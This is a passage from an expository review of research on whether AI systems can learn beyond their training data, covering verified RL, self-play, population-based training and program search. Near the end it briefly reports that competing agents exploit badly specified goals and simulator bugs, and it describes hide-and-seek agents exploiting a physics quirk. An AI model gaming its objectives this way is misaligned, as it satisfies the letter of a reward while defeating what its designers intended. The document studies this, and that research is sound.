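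Longer training might achieve more. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's developers argued that their method for prolonged training could substantially expand a model's reasoning in areas where the original was weak. Wu and colleagues gave two ProRL models and their original up to 16,384 attempts per question. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never did, mostly outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. On some puzzles, ProRL kept its lead however many attempts the models had, so part of the expansion seems real. On others, the lead disappeared as attempts increased. In a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96 per cent correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the original, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts.

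Some of the improvement comes from finishing answers within the token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their originals on physics and mathematics. When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the change in scores came from changes in how often the models finished. With a higher limit, the trained models were right more often, but problems that the original had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to their scores. However, all the originals had already learned from stronger models, which may have left less for further training to add.

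A few token choices can account for much of the improvement from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an original model answer 120 contest problems, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the original's. This affected only about 4 per cent of tokens, yet it recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement in pass@1, which training had raised from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Just making the original begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. The original could evidently do most of the reasoning but often went wrong at a few points.

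The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from less common tasks. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3 per cent of problems and its starting model solved 85.7 per cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar improvement at every number of attempts for agents that search for information.

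### New combinations of old skills

A model that gets better at familiar steps can also find entirely new solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will succeed in 12 per cent of attempts. In a test with 256 attempts, this would look like a new ability, although training only sharpened old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that verified training creates new abilities in this way, by improving the steps that a model can combine into longer solutions.

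The model can't start with the 20-step problems, because it would almost never receive a reward, but it can practise on shorter ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models that trained on problems joined in pairs did much better on chains of three than models that trained on single problems. The average score rose from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and new arrangements of the steps, though some arrangements remained difficult.

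A model that can do each part of a problem can't always learn to solve the whole problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on chained problems only if the model had already seen some chained examples, even though it could do each part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), training greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most tests that required a new strategy.

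On balance, verified training seems to create some new abilities, mostly by combining skills the model already has. It seldom produces a strategy that the model had almost no chance of trying before training. But most of these experiments used fairly small open models, so the conclusion may not hold for the systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

### What can raise the ceiling

Even pure sharpening counts as learning from novel data, because the model can't reliably predict which answers are right and improves once it learns them. But the supply of such data may run out. If training only turns occasional successes into regular ones, the model Yue and colleagues studied could eventually solve at most about 67 per cent of its training problems at the first attempt, and that ceiling fell to 64 per cent during training.

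Data from outside can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the same mathematics dataset using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, which imitates example solutions. On one of their tests, reinforcement learning scored higher with a single attempt, by 40.8 per cent to 36.0, but supervised training scored higher with 256 attempts, by 66.9 per cent to 55.2.

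The two methods can work together. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) locates problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in several model families. But help during training doesn't always carry over. Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, and found no clear benefit on new problems over ordinary reinforcement learning.

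### Rewriting text for pre-training

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text, or write new text, for use in pre-training. Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which synthetic data improved language models. In their own experiment, they trained models on the same chess games in two formats that differed only in order, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but the reverse requires reconstructing the game.

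The second format was harder for the models to predict, but they learned more from it. After further training on new tasks, models trained on it solved chess puzzles as well as the other models and were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead. The dataset contained no new games, so rearranging it had made more of its information usable. The difference in how much structure the models learned appeared only with enough compute.

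A model might turn a textbook chapter into exercises or write out steps that the author skipped, and a later model could learn from the result if the steps are right. But if the model that rewrites the chapter is more capable than the one that learns from it, it may also add knowledge that the chapter lacked. An improvement in the later model is then not good evidence that a model can learn from its own output.

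### What supplies the novelty

In most of these cases, something besides the model's own writing makes the data new.

| Training data | What supplies the novelty | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected output | Nothing | At best, where it began |
| Answers checked against an answer key | The model's search and people's solutions | Problems that the model never solves |
| Proofs checked by a program | The model's search and the verifier | Proofs that the model never finds |
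| Solutions from a stronger model | Outside data | What the stronger model can do |
| Text rewritten by an equally capable model | Computation | What the original text implies |

Many tasks have no verifier. No program can reliably check whether a business plan is sound or whether an essay contains a good new idea. For these tasks, a model can rely on its own confidence instead. One method raises the probability of each possible response to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, these become about 84 and 16 per cent. The model will be right more often if the answer it favoured was correct and less often if it wasn't, but it has learned nothing about whether that answer is correct.

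Zhang and colleagues tested this method on models that had received no verified training. On MATH-500, a fairly easy set of problems, it raised one model's score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, whereas training with a verifier raised it to 84.4. The method brought no consistent gain on harder contest problems. Yang notes that other researchers have reproduced much of the benefit of reinforcement learning with similar methods, and even with spurious rewards, so some of the improvement from verified training may have little to do with the information the verifier provides. But a model that only becomes more confident in its existing preferences will eventually stop improving.

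For tasks like these, new information has to come from people's judgements or from trying things out, so the difficulty of evaluation remains. Competitive games are easier, because the rules determine who has won. A model can also set tasks for copies of itself, but it still needs a reliable way to mark the answers.

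## Whether competition keeps producing new problems to learn from

A competitive game gives a learner reliable feedback on its play, and the opponent also supplies problems to learn from. If both sides keep improving, each might face new problems for as long as they play, which the theory of interacting agents depends on.

### How an arms race produces data

An equal opponent gives a beginner both wins and losses to compare. If a learner wins with probability p, the average information in the result of a game, in bits, is

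H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a game that ends in a win or a loss provides an average of 1 bit of information when a player's chance of winning is 0.5, and about 0.011 bits when it is 0.001. One game against an equal is therefore as informative as about 88 games against an opponent who wins 999 times in 1,000.

An arms race also makes old strategies stop working. For example, once a chess program's opponent learns to defend against early attacks, the program has to find another way to win.

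An even score doesn't prove that anyone is learning, however. Two people betting on coin tosses also win half the time each.

### Going round in circles

Arms races can fail by cycling through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors program trains only against its latest opponent. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger games can cycle too, because a program that forgets how to beat an old strategy can lose to it again. They cite an analysis that found cycles even among versions of AlphaGo and Zen, an earlier Go program.

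The usual remedy is to train against a large and varied pool of past opponents. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors program adds each move it chooses to a pool and always picks the move that does best against the whole pool. If it starts with rock, it then picks paper until paper fills two thirds of the pool, after which scissors becomes the better choice. Over time, the pool approaches a third of each move, and no move beats it. This stops the program from cycling through the same moves in response to its latest opponent, but leaves it with nothing to learn. A richer game may offer more to learn, because a plan that beats both early attackers and patient defenders has to be better than one that beats only the attackers.

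### What competition produced in games

AlphaZero played only against its current self, not against a pool of opponents. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, then won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Leibo and colleagues think such programs show that self-play can keep producing new ideas in games as large as chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, rediscovered several standard sequences used by human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations. The chess openings AlphaZero played most often also changed during training. It learned to sacrifice pieces for a better position in ways that surprised people and have since influenced professional play. Leibo and colleagues presume that AlphaZero dropped its earlier strategies because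 it had found better ones, which would mean it was improving rather than cycling through the same strategies.

AlphaZero's discoveries were all about board games. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) looked for more widely useful skills in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, ramps and movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps, although nobody rewarded them for doing so.

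| Games played, roughly | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
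| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last step. Seekers could ride boxes only because the researchers had programmed movement so that an agent standing on a box could push itself along and take the box with it. Competition rewarded the seekers for finding such a trick, but the simulated world had to allow it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this world allows a limited range of strategies and would probably not produce more than these six. Fewer appeared when the researchers made the layouts less varied.

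They also trained agents with curiosity instead of competition, by rewarding them for reaching situations they had seldom visited. These agents moved the boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted as part of the situation, but much less when everything they could observe counted. Someone therefore had to direct their curiosity to the boxes, while the hiders and seekers learned to use them through competition without such help.

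The skills learned in hide-and-seek didn't transfer well. On five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, agents trained in hide-and-seek did slightly better than both curious agents and agents starting from scratch on three: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. Curious agents were slightly better at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight. Most surprisingly, agents trained in hide-and-seek learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled in the network for further training to easily reuse any one of them.

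Other projects from the same period trained populations of agents. In DeepMind's Capture the Flag project (2019), 30 agents learned by playing with and against one another in teams, on maps that changed from game to game. In a tournament, they won more often than strong human players.

AlphaStar (2019), DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then trained in a league. The league included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how separate pools of opponents forced the agents to learn particular strategies and kept them robust against many styles of play. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. But competition alone didn't produce the variety AlphaStar needed, since it began by imitating human games and its designers chose the kinds of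 opponents it faced.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then all move at once. Cicero (2022), Meta's program for the game, combined a system for planning moves with a language model for negotiating. In 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than once. Self-play could help with the planning but not with the language. Unlike a chess program, which can beat people without sharing their habits, a program that must cooperate with people has to know their conventions. Two copies of a program might come to use "banana" to mean "I will support your fleet", which would work between them but mean nothing to a human ally. Cicero therefore needed messages from tens of thousands of human games.

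### Why strategies thin out as players improve

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that competitive games people enjoy are shaped like spinning tops, with few ways to play terribly, a huge number of ways to play moderately well, and few ways to play superbly. In this picture, a game's strategies are stacked from weakest to strongest, and the stack is wider where more strategies beat one another in cycles. A club player's favourite opening may beat some equals and lose to others, but results among the strongest players depend more on skill than on style.

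"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games with many moves contain enormous cycles of strategies. Suppose each strategy has a number, which a player signals through its early moves. Both players then know which strategies have met and can steer the game to a result assigned in advance to that pair. If each player can signal n bits while either player can still win, the assigned results can form a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. In Go, each player can signal about 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, which allows a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A program could beat its predecessor at every step of that cycle and, after more steps than there are atoms in the universe, be no stronger than when it began. These strategies are weak and artificial, but they show that an endless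 supply of new opponents doesn't guarantee progress.

To find the rest of the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly by varying how thoroughly search programs examined possible moves. They found the mix of strategies that no other strategy could beat on average, set its members aside as the strongest group, and repeated this with the remaining strategies. In nine real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the groups of middling strength were the largest, and groups towards the top were smaller.

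They also simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, the weakest strategy that could beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations kept cycling, but above a critical size, nearly all populations reached the best strategies. A large population covers enough styles that a newcomer must be stronger, not just different, to beat it. Without that coverage, a program may beat every opponent it knows and still have weaknesses. Human players found such weaknesses in OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 through self-play. A program that starts out strong needs less variety, because there are fewer styles near the top. This may be why AlphaZero, which had search to help it from the beginning, didn't need a league.

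Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use this result to argue that arms races in two-player zero-sum games stop producing new skills. They conclude that compounding innovation appears possible only outside such games.

### Whether two-player zero-sum games are the problem

It is certain that learning in such a game can come to an end. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average score when the players use strategies x and y, which may be random mixes of moves. In any finite two-player zero-sum game,

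max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold it to. Once both play strategies that achieve this common value, neither can gain by changing, so neither gives the other a reason to explore.

Not every two-player zero-sum game has the spinning-top shape, however. Czarnecki and colleagues found an exception in Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields and the player who wins more battlefields wins the game. With six soldiers and three battlefields, 3-3-0 beats 2-2-2, 4-1-1 beats 3-3-0, and 2-2-2 beats 4-1-1. In their sample, the groups of strategies kept growing as skill increased. This variety is rather dull, since much of it comes from reordering the same numbers, but it shows that having two players with opposed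 interests isn't enough to cause the narrowing.

A program can still have a lot to learn even if there are few strategies at the highest level of play. A strategy for Go here means a complete plan for every position that could arise, so a program could play trillions of games while approaching just one strategy. While a program is far from perfect play, how much it has left to learn depends more on that distance than on the number of strategies at the top. Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess or full-size Go.

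Learning can also stop in games with more players or shared interests. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game, whatever the number of players and their payoffs, has at least one combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Learners don't always reach such a combination, and games with alliances and trade may give them more to discover on the way. But existing multi-agent systems usually settle down or cycle, according to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, and many of these systems let agents cooperate.

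The actions a game allows probably matter more. Suppose one player sets a problem whose answer a computer can check, and scores a point if the other fails to solve it. Although this is a two-player zero-sum game, mathematics alone could supply new problems for centuries. But one player could win every time by multiplying two enormous prime numbers and asking the other to find them from the product, and neither would learn anything.

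### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that rules out this trick. One language model both sets and solves problems. To set one, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The reward for setting a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is 0 if s is 0 or 1. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one that it solves half the time earns 0.5, and the prime-number trick earns nothing. The setter gains only if the solver sometimes succeeds, so the two aren't pure opponents.

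Absolute Zero, which trains a model on problems the model sets itself, began with a single example, a program that returned whatever it was given. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. The best similar model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6, but it had started from a general-purpose version of the same model, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. Human-written problems also produced a higher score with Llama-3.1-8B, 20.5 compared with 19.2. Among models that started from the coding version, those trained on human-written problems scored at most 44.3, below Absolute Zero's 50.4. Although the method needs no human-written problems, all these models had already learned from human text and code.

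Training the model to set better problems contributed only a small part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the general-purpose model only for solving problems and asked it to write new ones, it scored 45.4, which kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points that the full method gained. Withholding earlier problems as examples lowered the score more, by 3.0 points, possibly because the new problems became less varied. On tasks like those used in training, a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters kept improving.

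*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports stronger evidence that adapting problems to the learner helps. One model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them, and its failed repairs become new bugs for it to solve. A model trained only to repair bugs left over from earlier rounds of self-play did worse than one that kept inventing new bugs. This comparison isolates the effect of adaptation better than the one in *Absolute Zero*, where the same model wrote and solved the problems, so they could still change as it improved.

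Even here, the contest could become trivial. When the researchers simply told the model to introduce bugs, it made superficial one-line changes and learned little from them. More careful instructions produced more useful bugs. The method also depends on a large supply of human-written software, which gives the model a much richer environment than an empty room with boxes.

### Language models that play games

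Sutskever objects that traditional self-play trains skills that are too narrow. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple games could teach a language model something broader. Models played against themselves for 400 training steps in tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Other copies of the models imitated 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics.

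| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped every model, but much less for the last two, which developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason.

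Self-play also worked better than playing a fixed opponent. A model that trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16, 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, and the gains levelled off. The opponent was still challenging, since a 62.5 per cent chance of winning still gives 0.95 bits of information per game. Liu and colleagues think the model had learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

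It is less clear that self-play kept producing new problems. When the self-play model played the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, it won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16, 51.7 per cent at step 128 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. Liu and colleagues take these even scores as a sign that the opponent became harder to beat as the model improved. But the scores would also be even if the model had almost stopped improving at the games, and there is little to learn in them. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, and an optimal strategy for Kuhn poker can be written in a few lines.

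Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. The gain more likely came from general habits of reasoning, such as working through the possible cases one by one, than from a growing stock of strategies. According to an AI judge, this habit appeared in 72 per cent of games late in training and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions.

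Some of the improvement may simply have come from learning to make legal moves. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker than a player who moved at random. An instruction-tuned model without self-play won 57.6 per cent of its games across six types of game, close to the self-play model's 59.5 per cent. As with training on verified answers, it is hard to tell how much of the gain was new ability.

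Self-play can also make a model worse. The two sides of a game may have unequal chances, as when one player moves first. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each side's average result from its rewards, so that a win from the better side earned less credit. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps and answered with only a move. Its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

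### Programs that fight one another

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a much richer game, Core War, in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash one another. A warrior can copy itself, overwrite its rivals' instructions or rewrite its own, and in principle the game can express any computation. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors, while a selection procedure kept the best warrior of each style. In every round, the system evolved a new champion to fight all the earlier champions at once. Only the warriors improved, because nobody trained the language model on the results.

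As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. Warriors that evolved against a growing line of champions got better with each round at fighting human warriors they had never met. One that the researchers singled out beat or tied with 84.5 per cent of the human warriors. Using up to ten past champions as opponents, instead of only the latest, also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 per cent.

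Varied opponents clearly helped, but this baseline used one fixed opponent at a time. A warrior that evolved against ten assorted human warriors might be just as versatile, even though those opponents would never adapt to it. Testing one would show how much of the benefit came from the arms race and how much from variety.

The arms race also slowed. Champions changed less between rounds, and separate runs that started with different warriors drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as before. Some slowing was inevitable, because by the tenth round the newest champion is only one of ten opponents and so changes the problem very little. That doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak, and on their fitted curve it would take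 an exponential number of rounds to complete.

These warriors were narrowing towards one general style even though each new one fought several opponents at once. But the earlier champions never changed in response to the newcomers. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time in a shared world, where one warrior's success would change the conditions for the others.

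## Whether population pressure drives agents to new behaviour

When animals share a world, one group's success can make life harder for everyone, including its own members. Suppose a meadow produces 100 units of food a day, a rocky hillside produces 30, and the animals in each place share the food equally. Three animals in the meadow get 33 units each, so none of them gains by leaving. A fourth would get 25 there but 30 on the hillside. Although the hillside was always available, it became worth using only when the meadow filled up.

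### Crowding in nature and on farms

Over many generations, crowding can help turn one species into several that live in different ways, a process called adaptive radiation. The Galápagos finches descend from a single species, but they now include birds with heavy beaks for cracking seeds and birds with thin beaks for catching insects. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite mathematical models in which competition for limited resources produces this kind of diversity, and give radiations that follow the colonisation of new territory as an example. New territory also offers plenty of unused food, so crowding may produce little diversity where there is no other food to switch to.

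The economist Ester Boserup argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that crowding also leads farmers to change their methods. Where land is plentiful, they can clear a patch of forest, grow crops for a year or two and leave it to recover for decades. As the population grows, they have to return to each field sooner, which takes more weeding, manure, ploughing or irrigation. These methods produce more food per hectare but often less per hour of work, so farmers have little reason to adopt them until land is scarce.

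Critics object that better farming also allows populations to grow, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Crowding has sometimes exhausted the soil without leading to better methods, and nearby markets can encourage intensive farming even where land is plentiful. Boserup's theory also explains the adoption of intensive methods better than their invention, because farmers may have known the methods long before they needed them.

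*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2019) takes its main example from human prehistory. After leaving Africa, people learned to find water in the Australian desert and to hunt seals under Arctic ice. The paper cites research that attributes human migration mainly to climate change and growing populations, and says there is no evidence that curiosity played a role. The lack of evidence is a weak argument against curiosity, which would leave few traces for archaeologists to find. But the example suggests that necessity can drive people to explore a great deal.

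### How Malthusian reinforcement learning works

Leibo and colleagues built this pressure into a learning algorithm. They named it after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to population growth. Its agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network, so each member's experience changes how all of them behave. The agents play on islands, which are separate copies of the same game. Each round has four steps:

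1. The algorithm assigns every member of a species to an island at random, using the species' current probability for each island.
2. The agents on each island play one game together.
3. The algorithm uses the experience of all members to train the species' network.
4. It raises the probability of the islands where the species earned more than average and lowers the others.

The probability of island i is a softmax of adjustable weights w:

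μ_i = e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j)

Let φ_i be the average reward of the species' members on island i. The fourth step, which the paper writes as a gradient, works out to

w_i ← w_i + α μ_i (f_i − f̄), where f_i = φ_i − η ln μ_i

Here α is the step size, and f̄ is the average of f over all islands, weighted by μ. The entropy term, −η ln μ_i, grows as an island empties, which keeps a few members of the species on islands where it does badly.

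Suppose a species has 100 members, split evenly between two islands. The 50 on island 1 share 300 units of food and average 6 each, while the 50 on island 2 share 100 units and average 2. Let α be 0.1 and η be 1. The entropy term adds 0.69 on both islands, so f is 6.69 on island 1 and 2.69 on island 2, with an average of 4.69. The weight of island 1 rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, and the weight of island 2 falls by the same amount. The probability of island 1 becomes 0.55, so about 55 members play there in the next round. If the island still provides 300 units of food, they average only 5.5 each and have to find more food to average 6 again.

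If nobody finds any, the migration eventually stops. Without the entropy term, it would stop when everyone earns 4, with 75 members on island 1 and 25 on island 2. With the entropy term, it stops at about 70 and 30.

The total number of individuals is fixed, because unlimited growth would require unlimited computing power. An island can therefore gain members only if others lose them, and Leibo and colleagues accept that their algorithm is really a model of migration. This makes it less Malthusian than its name suggests. If the members of a species discovered a better way to feed, it could easily raise their reward by the same amount on every island, because they share a network. Each island's reward relative to the average would then stay the same, so no island would become more crowded and the discovery would create no new pressure.

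### Finding food out of sight

Leibo and colleagues tested the algorithm in a game called Clamity, in which agents start as clam larvae in the middle of a large grid. A larva can swim or settle. Once it settles, it can't move, but it grows a shell and filters food from the water until the game ends after 250 steps. Clams whose shells touch get no food. Richer feeding patches lie more than ten steps from the start, but a larva can see only seven squares in each direction.

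For a larva on its own, settling immediately is a local optimum. If a settled clam earned 1 unit per step, settling at step 4 instead of step 5 would raise its total from 245 units to 246. The learner therefore settles earlier and earlier. To find a patch, it would have to keep swimming in one direction while losing food at every step and seeing nothing new.

In a crowd, larvae that settle immediately end up touching and get no reward. Each can do better by swimming a little farther than its neighbours, and if the crowd is large enough, some eventually reach the patches. This is exploration by exploitation, because no larva has to try an action that looks worse than the alternatives.

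The researchers then tested agents alone, after training them in four ways. The curiosity reward in the table is given to an agent for reaching situations it predicted badly.

| Training | Behaviour when alone |
|---|---|
| Alone | Settled immediately |
| Alone, with a curiosity reward | Found a patch occasionally, mostly early in training |
| In a fixed crowd of 32 | Found the patches, but less consistently, and later went back to settling immediately |
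| In crowds of changing size | Found the patches and kept going to them |

The species in the last row had 960 members playing in crowds for every one playing alone. Its members had learned to reach the patches under competition, but they still reached them when they had no competitors.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the crowd, since even the fixed group of 32 discovered the patches. Changing the crowd's size appears to have made the discovery more reliable and kept the agents from forgetting it. But this evidence comes from comparing learning curves, and Leibo and colleagues say only that the fixed group was "apparently" less consistent. The fixed group also lived on a single island, while the other population was spread over many islands with crowds of different sizes, so the comparison changed more than one thing. Varying the sizes at random, regardless of how much the agents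 earned, would show whether the link between success and crowding matters.

The changing population had one clear practical advantage, because it indicated how many agents the game needed. Leibo and colleagues chose 32 for the fixed group because the most successful islands in the earlier runs had settled at about that size.

### Dividing up the work

The second game, Allelopathy, tests whether agents can learn to specialise. The agents are plant-eating animals in a field with two types of shrub, each of which slows the growth of the other. An animal earns 1 for its first shrub, 2 for the next one of the same type, and so on up to 250, but drops back to 1 whenever it switches. Eating 100 shrubs of one type earns 5,050, compared with 100 for alternating between types. Specialists in different shrubs also help each other, because eating one type lets more of the other grow.

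In another version of the game, one type of shrub is much more common, but the reward for each one stops rising at 8, so eating 100 in a row earns only 772. Every animal would rather specialise in the rarer type, but specialists in either type do better when specialists in the other are present.

Leibo and colleagues compared a single species of 960 members with four species of 240 members each. The four species earned more, both in total and per individual, in both versions of the task. A single network has to learn to eat both shrubs and to decide which animal eats which. With several networks, one that happens to eat slightly more of one shrub gets better at eating it, which makes the other shrub more attractive to its neighbours. The number of each species on an island can also change, so the designer doesn't need to know the right mix.

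This result is stronger evidence for having several separate learners than for population pressure, because the single species also had changing populations. The four species also had four networks' worth of adjustable parameters between them, so a single species with a larger network would have been a useful comparison.

### Where the pressure stops

Both games suit the algorithm. In Clamity, crowding pushes the larvae away from the centre, towards the patches they need to find. If a patch had fed only clams that settled side by side, crowding would have driven the clams apart and they would have missed the food. Competition can prevent cooperation in this way, a limit that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge.

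The pressure also disappears once the agents have spread out enough. Leibo and colleagues argue that agents need never settle into a local optimum, because growing populations keep changing the problem. But they note that population sizes can rise and fall endlessly without any progress. The Clamity experiment contains one main discovery, and the Allelopathy experiment rewards one division of labour. Neither shows one discovery leading to another, as compounding innovation would require.

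Competition can also reward agents for finding loopholes. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, competition in artificial life and evolutionary computing has produced innovations that surprised researchers by exploiting badly specified goals or errors in the simulated world. These count as new behaviour, but an agent that learns to exploit a bug in one simulator may have learned nothing that is useful elsewhere.

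### Islands in program search

Systems that search for computer programs also use islands, although for a different purpose. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. Every island starts with the same simple program. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

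1. It picks an island at random and shows the language model two of that island's programs, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. The model writes a new program based on them.
3. If the program works, FunSearch stores it on the same island with its score.

Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the worse half of its islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments instead of one large experiment. If one gets stuck with programs that are hard to improve, a more promising one can replace it.

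FunSearch made progress on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate can take three values, and lines wrap around at the edges. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. It also found better rules for packing items into containers as they arrive. On one test with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03 per cent more containers than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for a standard rule that always chooses the tightest fit.

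*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to FunSearch that can modify whole files of code. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also work recursively on larger matrices. They also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Another of its programs speeds up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting their total training time by 1 per cent.

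AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts solutions into niches by features such as length and keeps the best solution in each. A short program can then survive even if a longer one scores higher. Novikov and colleagues don't give the exact settings, but *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes those of a related system. By default, that system keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and copies each island's best program to the neighbouring islands every 25 rounds.

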